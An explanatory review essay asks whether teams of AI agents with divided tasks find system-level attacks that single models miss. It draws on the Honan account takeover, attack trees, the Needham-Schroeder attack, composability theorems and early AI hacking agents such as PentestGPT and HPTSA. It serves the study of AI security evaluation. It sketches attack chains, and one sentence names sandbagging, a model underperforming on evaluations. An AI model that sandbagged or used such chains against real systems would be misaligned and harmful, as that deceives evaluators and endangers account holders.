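# Can teams of AI agents with divided tasks find system-level attacks that single models miss?

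## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Whole-system adversarial reasoning means working out how an attacker could reach a goal by combining properties of several parts of a system, including parts that are secure on their own. Security engineers have long done this by hand, which is slow because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Researchers now also use AI systems that run on language models. Some researchers have one AI system analyse everything. Others divide the analysis among a team, so that one member traces the data, another studies how users prove who they are, and another checks the cryptography. Each member then has less to read, but there might be no member who sees every part of a combination, so someone has to combine their findings.

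Experiments are needed to determine whether teams of AI agents can find system-level attacks, and whether they do so better than one AI system working alone. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "a team", "working alone" and "better". A 2012 case that didn't involve AI helps define these terms.

### The takeover of Mat Honan's accounts

In August 2012 attackers seized the online accounts of the technology journalist Mat Honan and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Honan (2012) described the attack a few days later in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, based partly on what one of the attackers had told him. The attackers wanted his three-character Twitter name. Amazon's telephone support let them into his Amazon account, which displayed the last four digits of his payment cards. Apple's telephone support accepted those digits and a billing address as proof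 that the caller was Honan. The attackers then used his Apple email to get into his Gmail account, which listed the Apple address for recovery, and used Gmail to get into his Twitter account. Apple's records put the call to its support line at 4:33 p.m., and by 5:12 the attackers were posting under his name.

Amazon and Apple closed the route within days. *Apple, Amazon Change Security Policies After Hack of Journalist's Accounts* (Prince, 2012) reported that Amazon changed its procedure on 6 August and that Apple suspended password resets by telephone. In SecurityWeek's *Amazon and Apple Change Policies After Journalist Attacked*, Amazon confirmed that the exploit no longer worked.

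Suppose three specialists had reviewed these systems a month earlier, each with a narrow brief. The data-flow analyst examines how Amazon handles card numbers, following one from the order form into storage and back out to the account page, which shows four digits. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can the full payment card number be printed on the consumer's copy* (2014), a later statement of the card industry's rule, allows a merchant to display at most the first six digits and the last four. The analyst therefore reports no problem.

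The authentication analyst, given Apple's procedure for callers who have lost their passwords, would probably have objected to it, because a billing address is easy to find and four digits of a card number make a weak secret. NIST, the US standards institute, later withdrew security questions as a way of proving identity. One reason, given in its *Authenticators and Verifiers*, is that they often rely on information that is "private but not secret". Card digits have the same defect. But an analyst who saw only Apple's side would have had to guess how easily a stranger could get the digits, and might have reported the procedure as a moderate weakness.

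The last analyst, assigned to cryptography, reviews the encryption and password storage at both companies and has nothing to report. That would have been correct for this attack. The attacker told Honan that he had neither guessed the password nor used brute force (trying passwords in bulk), and no step in the attack involved breaking a cipher.

Amazon considered it harmless to display the same information that Apple accepted as proof of identity. Only someone who knows both companies' rules can see that this makes a moderate weakness at Apple easy to exploit through a compliant Amazon web page.

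The Honan case is a messy example because Amazon's telephone support had a weakness that an analyst of Amazon's authentication could have found without knowing anything about Apple. Apple said that its staff had not fully followed internal policy, although its support line had twice told Honan that the procedure was normal, and Wired repeated it successfully on another account. Real attacks mix flaws inside one part with flaws that exist only between parts. A test of whole-system reasoning has to separate the two, or a narrow analyst will score well on it just by finding flaws inside one part.

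### Describing a system and a path through it

The three imaginary specialists were doing threat modelling, which means listing, usually from a design, what could be attacked, by whom and how. Fifteen practitioners reduced the method to four questions in a short statement, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether the job was good enough. They recommend a diverse group of experts and rounds of work that each cover a manageable portion of the system, but they also warn against losing sight of the big picture, since the parts of a model may depend on one another. The same tension between dividing the work and seeing the whole system runs through this subject.

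Threat modellers often begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enter a system, which processes handle them, where they are stored and who receives them. The technique dates from the 1970s, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, a chapter in a handbook on threat modelling. On the diagram, the analyst marks trust boundaries, the lines where data or requests pass between parts with different privileges. In Honan's case, one boundary lay between an unknown caller and Apple's support staff, who could reset passwords.

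Accurate diagrams of Amazon and Apple, placed side by side, would still have had no arrow between them for the four digits, because the attacker, not Amazon, gave the digits to Apple. Combining the partial diagrams is therefore not enough. Someone must also ask what an attacker could get in one place and use in another.

The answer to that question is an attack path, an ordered chain of steps from the attacker's starting point to the attacker's goal. For personal accounts there is an exact way to write such paths down. *User account access graphs (2019)* introduced a graph whose points are accounts, devices and credentials and whose arrows mean "gives access to". Some arrows count only in combination, and others are alternatives. In simplified form, Honan's setup comes to three lines:

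- Apple account: the password, OR (the billing address AND the last four card digits)
- Gmail account: the password, OR the Apple account
- Twitter account: the password, OR the Gmail account

Reading the graph upwards from Twitter shows that an address and four digits are enough to get in. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) used these graphs to interview twenty people about their own accounts. They call this kind of weakness a backdoor. An account has a backdoor, relative to a particular attacker, if that attacker can get in through a recovery method, either its own or a connected account's, but not through the primary login methods alone. Because connected accounts count, the weakness in the Apple account was also a weakness in the Twitter account.

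Once the three lines exist, a program can find the path. Writing them is the difficult part, because each comes from a different company's rules and the first matters only to someone who knows where card digits are displayed. The 2019 work states more generally that such problems "cannot be detected by considering each account in isolation".

### Models, agents and teams

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to generate outputs. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* uses this loop to distinguish agents from other systems. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and any division into roles. It can be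 as simple as a calculator app that helps a model with mathematics, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*.

A single agent is one model working in one continuing record of the task, even if the scaffold summarises that record along the way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, as one model instance controlling one sequential loop, including when it uses tools or criticises its own work. An agent team consists of several agents with separate records, which exchange messages or hand over results. The integrator is the agent or person who combines the partial findings.

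Ten copies of the same model with ten separate records form a team, so the number of different models does not determine whether a system is a team. A product called an "agent" may also be a team inside, since the Singapore glossary includes delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent may do.

Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between single agents and teams. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one stream, so any later step can draw on any earlier one. A team can explore in several directions at once, but its members must compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. The Honan case shows the kind of detail likely to be lost. Amazon's account page displays the last four digits, which complies with the rules, so a data-flow analyst who passes on only problems will leave it out. The integrator then receives a moderate concern about Apple and nothing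 about Amazon.

### Dividing the task and repeating it

Researchers can use several agents in two ways. In decomposition, different agents do different parts of a task, as with the three specialists. In replication, several agents each attempt the whole task, and researchers keep the best result. People call both arrangements teams, and both can beat one attempt by one agent, but for unrelated reasons.

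Replication improves the chance of finding an attack by adding more attempts. If one attempt finds a given attack with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10 per cent, ten attempts succeed about 65 per cent of the time, without any agent specialising or combining its findings with another's. The method needs a way to recognise the best result, which is easy when success can be tested directly and hard when the output is a list of suspicions about a design. In practice the gain is smaller than the formula gives, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

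Whether dividing the work helps depends partly on which facts the agents pass on to the integrator, the agent that combines their findings. Suppose an attack relies on two facts, each known to a different agent, and each agent independently has a 50% chance of reporting its fact. The integrator then receives both facts a quarter of the time, and still has to notice that together they allow an attack. But an agent with a small part of the system can read it closely, and may find facts that an agent covering the whole system would skim past. Experiments are needed to tell which effect is larger.

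The usual labels for teams do not show whether the agents have different tasks. Kim and colleagues sort teams by who communicates with whom. In an independent team, the agents work in isolation and the system pools their outputs. A centralised team routes everything through an orchestrator, a decentralised team lets members talk directly, and a hybrid does both. An independent team might be ten copies of an agent doing the same task or ten specialists doing different ones. Readers of a study therefore have to check how the task was divided as well as how the agents communicate. If a team of ten specialists beats one attempt by a single agent, that supports dividing the task only if ten attempts by the single agent would have done worse than the team.

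### Where the tests take place

Evidence on AI hacking comes mostly from a few kinds of test. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a security puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system, which allows automatic scoring. Many of these tasks involve only one flaw in one program, so they provide little evidence about attacks that combine flaws. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where someone can safely attempt a long attack. Its builders normally know at least one complete attack path, so they can measure how far along it an agent gets.

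In a penetration test, authorised experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a computer system, network or application to find and fix its weaknesses. A test on a real system is realistic, but there is no complete list of the possible attacks to compare the results with, so we can't tell how many a team missed.

A dangerous-capability evaluation may use CTFs or ranges, but its purpose is to test whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. Its value depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give. An evaluator who tries only a single agent will underestimate the danger if teams of the same model can do more.

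### Three claims and the evidence each would need

Someone who says that agent teams find attacks that single models miss may mean any of three things.

The mildest claim is that teams score higher on average. To support it, an evaluator needs a set of tasks, the same model on both sides, and enough repeated runs to rule out luck. Both sides should also have the same tools and comparable instructions. Kim and colleagues complain that existing comparisons vary prompts, tools and computing budgets along with the team structure, so nobody can tell which caused the difference. Even in a well-controlled comparison, a higher average is weak evidence that teams are better at finding attacks that combine components, because a team could also score higher by finding more flaws within single components.

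The matched-budget claim is more specific. It says that teams find cross-component attacks that a single agent misses when both have the same budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), money or time. This is the version that bears on whole-system reasoning, and testing it requires a much more demanding experiment. The attacks must span components, which an evaluator can check by giving an agent each component alone and confirming that it does not find the attack. The choice of budget also matters, because ten agents working in parallel can use the same number of tokens as a single agent and finish sooner, or run for the same number of hours and cost ten times as much. A fair design also includes replication as a third arm.

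To test whether teams find attacks that single models miss, the evaluator has to record which attacks each side found, not just how many. A team and a single model could each find six attacks out of ten and have only two in common. The evaluator also has to count false alarms, because a team that reported all 1,225 pairs of parts in a 50-part system as suspicious would catch every two-part attack without providing any useful information.

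A single model can miss an attack because it is unable to find it or because it finds it only in some runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A single agent that finds an attack in one run out of five on average is capable of finding it, but it will fail in all five runs of a study about a third of the time. The study could easily record the attack as one that only the team can find.

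The strongest version is the impossibility claim, that no single model can find such attacks. Taken literally, this is false whenever a team made up of copies of one model finds an attack, because one model has then found it. The claim therefore has to be about single agents. One success by an agent working alone refutes it for that attack. Repeated failures can't prove it, because a true success rate of 3 per cent is still plausible after a hundred failures in a row. The failures might also reflect poor elicitation, or sandbagging, which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s term for a model performing below its capabilities on an evaluation. And they would cover only the models tested, not later ones.

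Showing that a single agent can never find the system-level attacks a team finds would take an argument from principle, for instance that the relevant facts about a large system can never fit into one agent's record. But a single agent can keep notes in files and reread them, and given enough time it could take the team's roles one after another. Anyone making the argument would have to explain why that must fail.

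## 1975 to 2022: what security engineers learned about analysing systems in parts

Security engineers had to decide how to divide work among human analysts decades before AI agents could do it. They disagreed about when checking the parts separately justifies a conclusion about the whole system. By the early 2000s they had learned from several failures and proved a few theorems about this.

### Dividing the system and dividing the attack

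*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how hardware and software can protect stored information. One method is the protected subsystem, a set of programs and data that other programs can reach only through designated entry points. An analyst can examine the subsystem and its entry points without reading every program that might call it. Two of the paper's design principles also make separate checking easier. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection small and simple enough to inspect. Least common mechanism means minimising what different users share, because anything shared could carry information between them.

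Their glossary also defines complete isolation, in which nothing can flow between compartments. Analysing each compartment separately would be perfectly safe in such a system, but most useful systems have parts that exchange data.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) divides an attack into a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. As in the graph of Honan's accounts, the attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but all the branches at an AND node. An analyst assigns a cost to every leaf, then works up the tree, giving each OR node the cost of its cheapest branch and each AND node the total cost of its branches.

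Schneier's main example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. The tree showed that an attacker would do better to record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's disk than to attack the keys, even though people worried about key length. A cryptographer assigned only to the cipher would have missed both of these attacks.

Schneier also thought that trees would let specialists work separately. Someone who has finished the tree for PGP can attach it to a larger tree for a whole computer system, and the person working on the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree. He noted that this would suit a national security agency that wanted to keep its attack expertise in separate compartments.

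### A small tree and what it leaves out

Suppose the goal is to read an encrypted record. One analyst works on the encrypted file and another on the key, and together they produce this tree, with invented costs:

- Read the record: break the cipher (900), OR (get the encrypted file AND get the key)
- Get the encrypted file: steal a backup (30), OR take over the administrator's laptop (40)
- Get the key: bribe the person who holds it (50), OR guess the passphrase that protects it (200)

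The cheapest way to get the file costs 30 and the cheapest way to get the key costs 50, so the AND node costs 80. Breaking the cipher costs far more, so the root's value is also 80. A defender who expects attackers to spend no more than 60 would conclude that the record is safe.

Suppose the administrator's laptop also has a copy of the key. An attacker who takes over the laptop gets both for 40, so the record isn't safe. The file analyst listed the laptop but reported 30, the cost of the cheapest option, a stolen backup. Anyone who receives only the root values, 30 and 50, can't tell that the laptop was an option.

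Adding the laptop to the key analyst's branch helps, but it doesn't give the right total. The key now costs 40 and the file still costs 30, which adds up to 70. The calculation takes the cheapest option in each branch separately, so it doesn't account for one act that could serve both. To get the right answer, someone has to notice the overlap and draw a branch for it, or use a calculation method that tracks shared steps.

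An attack tree is a good way to record combinations and compare their costs, but analysts still have to think of the combinations. Schneier advised them to try to think of every attack, give the tree to someone else to extend, and repeat this, possibly for months. He accepted that they might still forget an attack.

### STRIDE and its trials on people

The STRIDE checklist makes this less dependent on inspiration. Its six letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that left no trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It became public in 1999 and is still the most widely used way to classify threats, according to *STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025).

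Analysts usually apply STRIDE to a data-flow diagram. All styles of these diagrams have the same four kinds of element, which *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists as external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. In STRIDE per element, the analyst asks which of the six threats apply to each element in turn. A diagram with 50 elements raises at most 300 questions, which a team can easily share out. Those elements form 19,600 groups of three, so a checklist for every combination would quickly become unmanageable.

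In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers each pair of elements that exchange data and asks what could go wrong between them. This can expose a mismatch between a sender and a receiver that each look fine alone. But the method covers only the data flows drawn on the diagram, so it would have missed the link between Amazon and Apple in the Honan case.

Tuma and colleagues extended STRIDE so that analysts concentrate on the critical parts of an architecture, and compared this version, eSTRIDE, with ordinary STRIDE in two industrial case studies. According to Jawad and colleagues' summary of the results, analysts using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats, but the total number of threats found in a given time was the same, and they worked less systematically. They therefore seem to have found more of the important threats and fewer of the minor ones, though two case studies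 are only suggestive. The results also leave open whether either method is good at finding attacks that combine components, since a high-priority threat can easily lie within one component.

Evaluating the results is a larger problem. Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out that there is no agreed benchmark for threat models. Experts can estimate precision, the share of reported threats that are real, by checking each reported threat. Measuring recall, the share of real threats that the analyst reported, requires a complete list of the real threats. If experts compile that list one element at a time, they will miss threats that arise from combinations of elements, and an analyst who also misses them will get a recall score that is too high.

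### Sound encryption in a flawed exchange

The best-known warning against checking parts separately comes from a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. (Schroeder was also one of the two authors of the 1975 paper.) Two people who have each other's public keys use it to prove to each other who they are. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, reduced the exchange to three messages:

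1. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

The reasoning seems solid. Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so whoever returns either number must be the person it was meant for.

Lowe found a way round it. Alice starts an ordinary session with a dishonest user of the same network, who re-encrypts her opening message for Bob and sends it on, pretending to be Alice. Bob replies with a message that only Alice can read, so the dishonest user forwards it to her. She takes it for the reply she was expecting, decrypts it and sends Bob's number to the dishonest user, who returns it to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe noted that if Bob is a bank, the dishonest user could ask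 him to transfer money out of Alice's account.

The attack depends on two simultaneous runs of the protocol, with a dishonest participant in one of them, and doesn't require breaking the encryption. An analyst who examined only the encryption would correctly report that it works, and one who followed a single run between Alice and Bob would also find nothing wrong.

Canetti, Meadows and Syverson explained in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (2002) that Needham and Schroeder missed the attack because they had assumed people would try to communicate securely only with those they trusted. The attack can't start unless Alice contacts someone untrustworthy. As networks grew, researchers came to assume that some participants would be dishonest, which made the protocol unsafe.

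The repair only requires Bob to add his own name to the second message. When the intruder forwards it, Alice sees Bob's name where she expected the intruder's and stops. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and fixing the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol using FDR*, used an automated checker to discover the attack and to show that the repaired protocol was secure in a small system. Lowe then proved that if the small system is secure, so is one of any size.

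That proof supports dividing the work, and so does a simplification in the 1995 paper. The full protocol has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. Denning and Sacco had already shown that those four don't guarantee that the keys are current. Lowe explicitly assumed that everyone already had the right keys and analysed only the other three messages. The simplification was harmless because anyone could see that the analysis depended on that assumption.

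### Protocols that are safe until they share a key

In Lowe's attack, one run of a protocol interferes with another run of the same protocol, but different protocols can also interfere with each other. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol to use the same keys as an existing one. The new protocol can be very strong on its own and still undermine the old one.

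Canetti and colleagues restate the finding in a general form, saying that for any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided that the two share some secret information. Examining a protocol alone, however carefully, therefore cannot show that it is safe alongside everything else that might use its keys. The condition is just as important, because it means analysts can look for insecure interactions where protocols share secrets.

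Canetti and colleagues also describe a flaw that arose by accident in a very early version of SSL, the protocol for securing web connections. This version had separate procedures for starting and resuming a session, and it allowed both weak and strong encryption. To prove its identity, the client signed the session key and a challenge from the server, but the signature didn't cover which procedure was under way or how strong the encryption was. An intruder who had broken the key of a weak session could therefore open a new session under strong encryption in the client's name and pass the server's challenge to the client. The client would return a valid signature because it thought it was resuming the weak session. Canetti and colleagues remark that analysts who examined the two procedures separately wouldn't have found this attack. Later versions prevented it by making the signature cover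 all the earlier messages.

Making each protocol stronger does not always prevent such trouble. Canetti and colleagues showed this with a modified protocol whose messages include the names of the sender, the receiver and the protocol, and their position in the sequence, so that a recipient can always tell whether a message is the right one. They call this about as strong a requirement as one could place on a protocol itself. Then they imagined an application that starts using the new key before the exchange has finished and encrypts any challenge it receives. An intruder can send it the text of a missing protocol message as a "challenge", and the application's answer completes the exchange. Alice then believes she has completed a handshake with Bob, although Bob took no part in it.

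### When two secure systems leak together

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, addressed a more basic problem than the oversights that might seem to explain the failures so far. Even if two systems each satisfy a definition of security, the system made by connecting them may not. Whether it does depends on the definition, and some reasonable definitions do not survive the connection.

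Deducibility security is one definition of security for a computer that handles both secret and public information. It requires that someone who sees only the public events can't rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives two systems that each meet this definition but fail it when combined.

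System A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then whether the total number of secret messages it had received and sent by then was odd or even. This reveals nothing about what it received, because A can send secret messages at any time, and one extra outgoing message changes odd to even or even to odd. System B works the same way, except that it waits for a "stop" from outside.

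When A and B are connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, and A's "stop" also stops B, every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and nothing else happens, both announce "odd". If A also receives one secret message from outside, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". A member of the public who hears different answers knows that a secret message has come in from outside.

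The leak is small, but according to the report, people can combine slightly leaky systems into very leaky ones. Each analyst correctly verified a property, but that property was too weak for the purpose.

The report traces the failure to a case that the definition didn't cover. A secret input on its own doesn't limit what B may announce later. But a secret input immediately followed by "stop" changes the count when B can no longer adjust it, so the effect differs from that of "stop" alone. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out by requiring that secret inputs never change the part of the system's internal state that determines its public behaviour. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) presented restrictiveness as a property that a larger system has whenever it is built by connecting systems that have it.

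How the parts connect also matters. A and B send messages to each other, which creates a feedback loop. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) studied noninterference, a related property under which secret inputs must not affect public outputs. They proved McCullough's conjecture that systems with this property keep it when connected without feedback, and they gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback. An engineer can therefore either verify a stronger property in each part or restrict how the parts connect.

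### Security as a property of the whole system

In *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), William Young and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further by applying an idea from safety engineering to attacks. Accidents can happen even when no component fails, because components that all work as designed can interact unsafely. Young and Leveson wanted analysts to pay less attention to threats as the immediate cause of a loss, and more to the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state.

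The resulting method, STPA-Sec, works from the top down. Analysts begin with the losses that the organisation can't accept. They then draw a control diagram showing who or what gives commands, who receives them and what feedback comes back. The diagram includes people and management as well as machines. Next they ask which commands would lead to a loss if given wrongly, withheld, given at the wrong time or kept up for too long. Finally, they work out how an attacker could cause this.

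STPA-Sec differs from STRIDE per element mainly in its order. It also breaks the problem into pieces, but analysts derive each piece from a loss to the whole system, so they know why it matters. There was little evidence for its advantage when Young and Leveson proposed it. In several comparisons, analysts using STPA, the safety method it is based on, had found the same scenarios as older techniques, plus many in which no component failed. For security there were only early case studies, and a formal comparison with teams using attack trees was still to come.

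In later slides, Leveson listed assumptions that justify taking a system apart for analysis. Components must behave the same alone as they do within the whole, they must not be subject to feedback loops or non-linear interactions, and analysts must be able to examine interactions between components one pair at a time. McCullough's pair of systems violates the assumption about feedback. The assumption about pairs fails if, for instance, a system splits a key into three pieces and three components each leak one, because no two pieces reveal the key.

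Leveson believes these assumptions no longer hold for today's tightly coupled, software-heavy systems. That seems right as a general warning, but some parts of a large system do have no feedback between them, and an analyst can check this. The list is probably more useful as a test to apply before dividing the work than as proof that nobody should divide it.

### What a part must guarantee: universal composability

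Cryptographers can say precisely when it is enough to analyse a protocol separately. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) introduced a framework in which protocols stay secure when they become parts of larger ones.

The proof begins with a description of what the part is supposed to do, written as an imaginary trusted helper called an ideal functionality, or *F*. For private messaging, *F* might pass a message from Alice to Bob and reveal only its length to the attacker. The description must include everything the attacker is allowed to learn or influence. If the real protocol also reveals when Alice is online, *F* must reveal that too, or the proof will fail.

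A real protocol *π* realises *F* if an attack on *π* never achieves more than some attack on *F* could. To make this exact, imagine an observer *Z*, the environment, who stands for everything else in the world. *Z* chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The requirement is that for every attacker *A* there is a simulated attacker *S* such that, for every environment *Z*,

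REAL(*π*, *A*, *Z*) ≈ IDEAL(*F*, *S*, *Z*)

Here REAL and IDEAL are *Z*'s outputs after interacting with each version, and ≈ means that *Z* is only negligibly better than chance at identifying which version it interacted with.

The theorem is about a larger protocol *ρ* that uses *F* as a component. Here *ρ*[*F*] is the version with the imaginary helper, and *ρ*[*π*] is the version with the real protocol in its place.

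If *π* realises *F*, then *ρ*[*π*] is as secure as *ρ*[*F*].

In particular, if *ρ*[*F*] realises a larger goal *G*, so does *ρ*[*π*]. This holds even if *ρ* uses many copies of *π* at once.

Advocates of dividing the work would want this guarantee. One analyst proves that *π* realises *F*, and another, who has never seen *π*, proves that *ρ* achieves *G* using *F*. Nobody then has to look for bad interactions between *π* and *ρ*, because the theorem rules them out.

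Showing that *π* is safe "for every environment" is much harder than showing that it is safe alone, because the analyst has to account for anything that might run alongside it, including protocols that an attacker has written to interfere with it. The basic theorem also requires that each copy of a protocol share no keys or other internal state with anything else, so it doesn't contradict Kelsey and colleagues, whose attack depends on shared keys.

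*F* and the root value of an attack tree are both summaries that let one person use another's work without reading it. A root value is a single number for a single goal, while *F* lists everything the part offers and everything it leaks. In the example of the encrypted record, a full description of the laptop would have listed the key.

Few real systems have anything like *F*. Engineers can write one for a key exchange, with effort. It is hard to imagine a mathematical description of a telephone support line that would allow a proof, since the staff may not follow the script.

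### Writing down what each part assumes

Designers can still work informally, using rules of thumb like those Canetti and colleagues gave at the end of their study of protocol failures. They advised designers to know what kind of attacker a protocol was built to withstand, and to check again before using it in a new setting. Applications shouldn't use a protocol's keys unaltered, or use its results before it has finished. Each message should identify the protocol it belongs to, so that nobody can pass it off as part of another.

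Most of these rules turn an unstated assumption into something that a person or a program can check. Lowe's repair did the same by putting Bob's name in the message. But a rule works only if both sides follow it. In the example of the application that encrypts any challenge, the protocol's messages already carried an identifier. Canetti and colleagues note that the attack would have been impossible if the application's messages had carried one too.

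The works on both sides of the debate are consistent with the idea that dividing the analysis works to the extent that analysts write down what each part assumes about the others and what it reveals to them, and someone then checks the assumptions against what the other parts reveal. Where McCullough's and Canetti's theorems apply, most of this checking happens in advance, because each part meets a requirement strong enough to cover whatever it is later connected to. In other systems, an integrator has to check the parts against each other case by case.

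That is a smaller job than analysing the whole system again, since the integrator can ignore how each part works inside. But the integrator still has to compare whatever one part treats as secret with whatever every other part discloses, including parts that aren't next to it on a diagram. People also leave out assumptions they don't know they are making, as Needham and Schroeder did when they took for granted that Alice would only contact people she trusted.

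## 2023 to 2025: the first hacking agents and the case for dividing the work

Human analysts divide up a large system because nobody can study all of it closely. The builders of the first AI hacking systems also divided the work to make up for a weakness in the language models of 2023. These models could often suggest a sensible next step in an attack, but they lost track of earlier findings and kept working on whatever they had looked at last. Builders hoped to fix this by having one model session handle the overall plan while others did the detailed work.

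Results improved quickly over the next two years, and builders often credited the team structure, though the quality of their evidence varies a lot. Most of their targets had a single flaw or several unrelated ones, so a high score is weak evidence that the agents can find attacks that combine components.

### PentestGPT and the problem of lost context

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) began by testing ordinary chatbots. They chose 13 deliberately vulnerable machines that people use to practise hacking, and split the standard solutions into a total of 182 steps. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard proposed commands, and a human expert typed them in and reported the results without adding any advice. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 of the steps. It broke into four of the seven easy machines, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones.

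Deng and colleagues then looked for the causes of 195 failed trials. The most common was lost context, which they recorded 74 times. GPT-4 could take in 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the version, and a single scanning tool could produce thousands. Once a conversation outgrew the limit, the model could no longer see the early findings. Even when everything fitted, the models gave too much weight to recent text. They pursued the latest idea until they had exhausted it and neglected services they had found earlier. Both habits are especially damaging when an attack depends on linking weaknesses in different services.

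PentestGPT's remedy was to copy human testing teams, in which a lead plans the work and junior testers carry out single tasks. It had three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. The reasoning module kept a tree of tasks, adapted from attack trees, and picked the next task. The generation module turned that task into commands, starting a fresh conversation each time. The parsing module shortened tool output before it went to the other modules. A person still ran the commands, so PentestGPT was closer to a set of advisory tools than to a team of agents.

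Using GPT-4, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more steps than GPT-4 alone and broke into six easy machines and two medium ones. Deng and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing one module at a time to see where the gain came from. Removing the parsing module made little difference. Without the generation module, the reasoning module had to write the commands itself, and the system did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone. Without the reasoning module, the system completed 53.6% as many steps as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone.

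This is evidence for separating planning from execution, at least with the models of 2023. A model that both kept the task tree and did the detailed work gained little from the tree. But dividing the work without maintaining an overall plan was worse than not dividing it.

Attacking one of the machines required combining two services, one that accepted uploaded files and one that displayed files on a website. GPT-4 alone found the weakness in the upload service but never connected it to the website. PentestGPT examined both services, detected that they held the same files, and completed the attack. Its reasoning module acted as the integrator because it had the results from both services. The example is encouraging, but it's a single case that the builders chose, and the upload service already looked suspicious by itself.

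The memory limits that motivated this design soon loosened. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) reports that models typically accepted 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in 2023 and 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024, when one of Google's models accepted up to a million. This weakened one argument for teams, but the other argument, that models concentrate on recent text, did not depend on the limit.

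### Cybench: when people divide the task

A team can fail because it divides a task badly. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by dividing the tasks themselves. They took 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions and wrote a series of questions for each, leading up to the hidden string. An agent attempted each task first without the questions, then with them in order. A single agent answered all the questions, so this tested decomposition without a team.

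The questions also gave away information. For one task, they revealed that one file contained login details and that another had a flaw in a login check. With one attempt per task, the results were mixed, although this much help should have made the agents do far better. Four of the eight models captured more flags with the questions, three captured fewer and one captured the same number. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, a gain of two tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%, a loss of one task.

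OpenAI's o1-preview was the clearest example of a model that could do many parts of a task but usually could not finish it. It correctly answered an average of 46.8% of the questions in a task, the highest of any model, but captured only 10% of the flags, whether or not it was given the questions.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two strongest models three attempts at each task, using four different scaffolds. The questions helped in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and made no difference in the other two. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result rose from 20% to 27.5%, and it solved a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. No model solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes without the questions. Dividing a task well could therefore extend what a model could do, but so could repeated attempts. GPT-4o's score on whole tasks rose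 from 12.5% to 17.5% when the best of three attempts was counted.

Zhang and colleagues note that a capture-the-flag task typically demonstrates one skill in a self-contained way. The task with the login details is an exception because the agent needed both the details and the flawed check, but the two were in neighbouring files of a small program.

### A planner, a manager and six specialists

The first prominent claim that a team of hacking agents outperformed a single agent came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HPTSA, which the group first presented in 2024. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people running the software. The group had earlier found that a single GPT-4 agent could exploit many published flaws if it had a description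 of them, but mostly failed without one. After trying one type of attack, the agent struggled to go back and try another.

HPTSA addresses this with three layers. A planner explores a website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw to investigate. A manager chooses a specialist for the job, reviews the result, and either sends the specialist back with better instructions or calls another. The third layer consists of six specialists: four that each concentrate on one common type of web flaw, one with an automatic scanner, and one generalist. Each specialist also has five or six documents about its subject.

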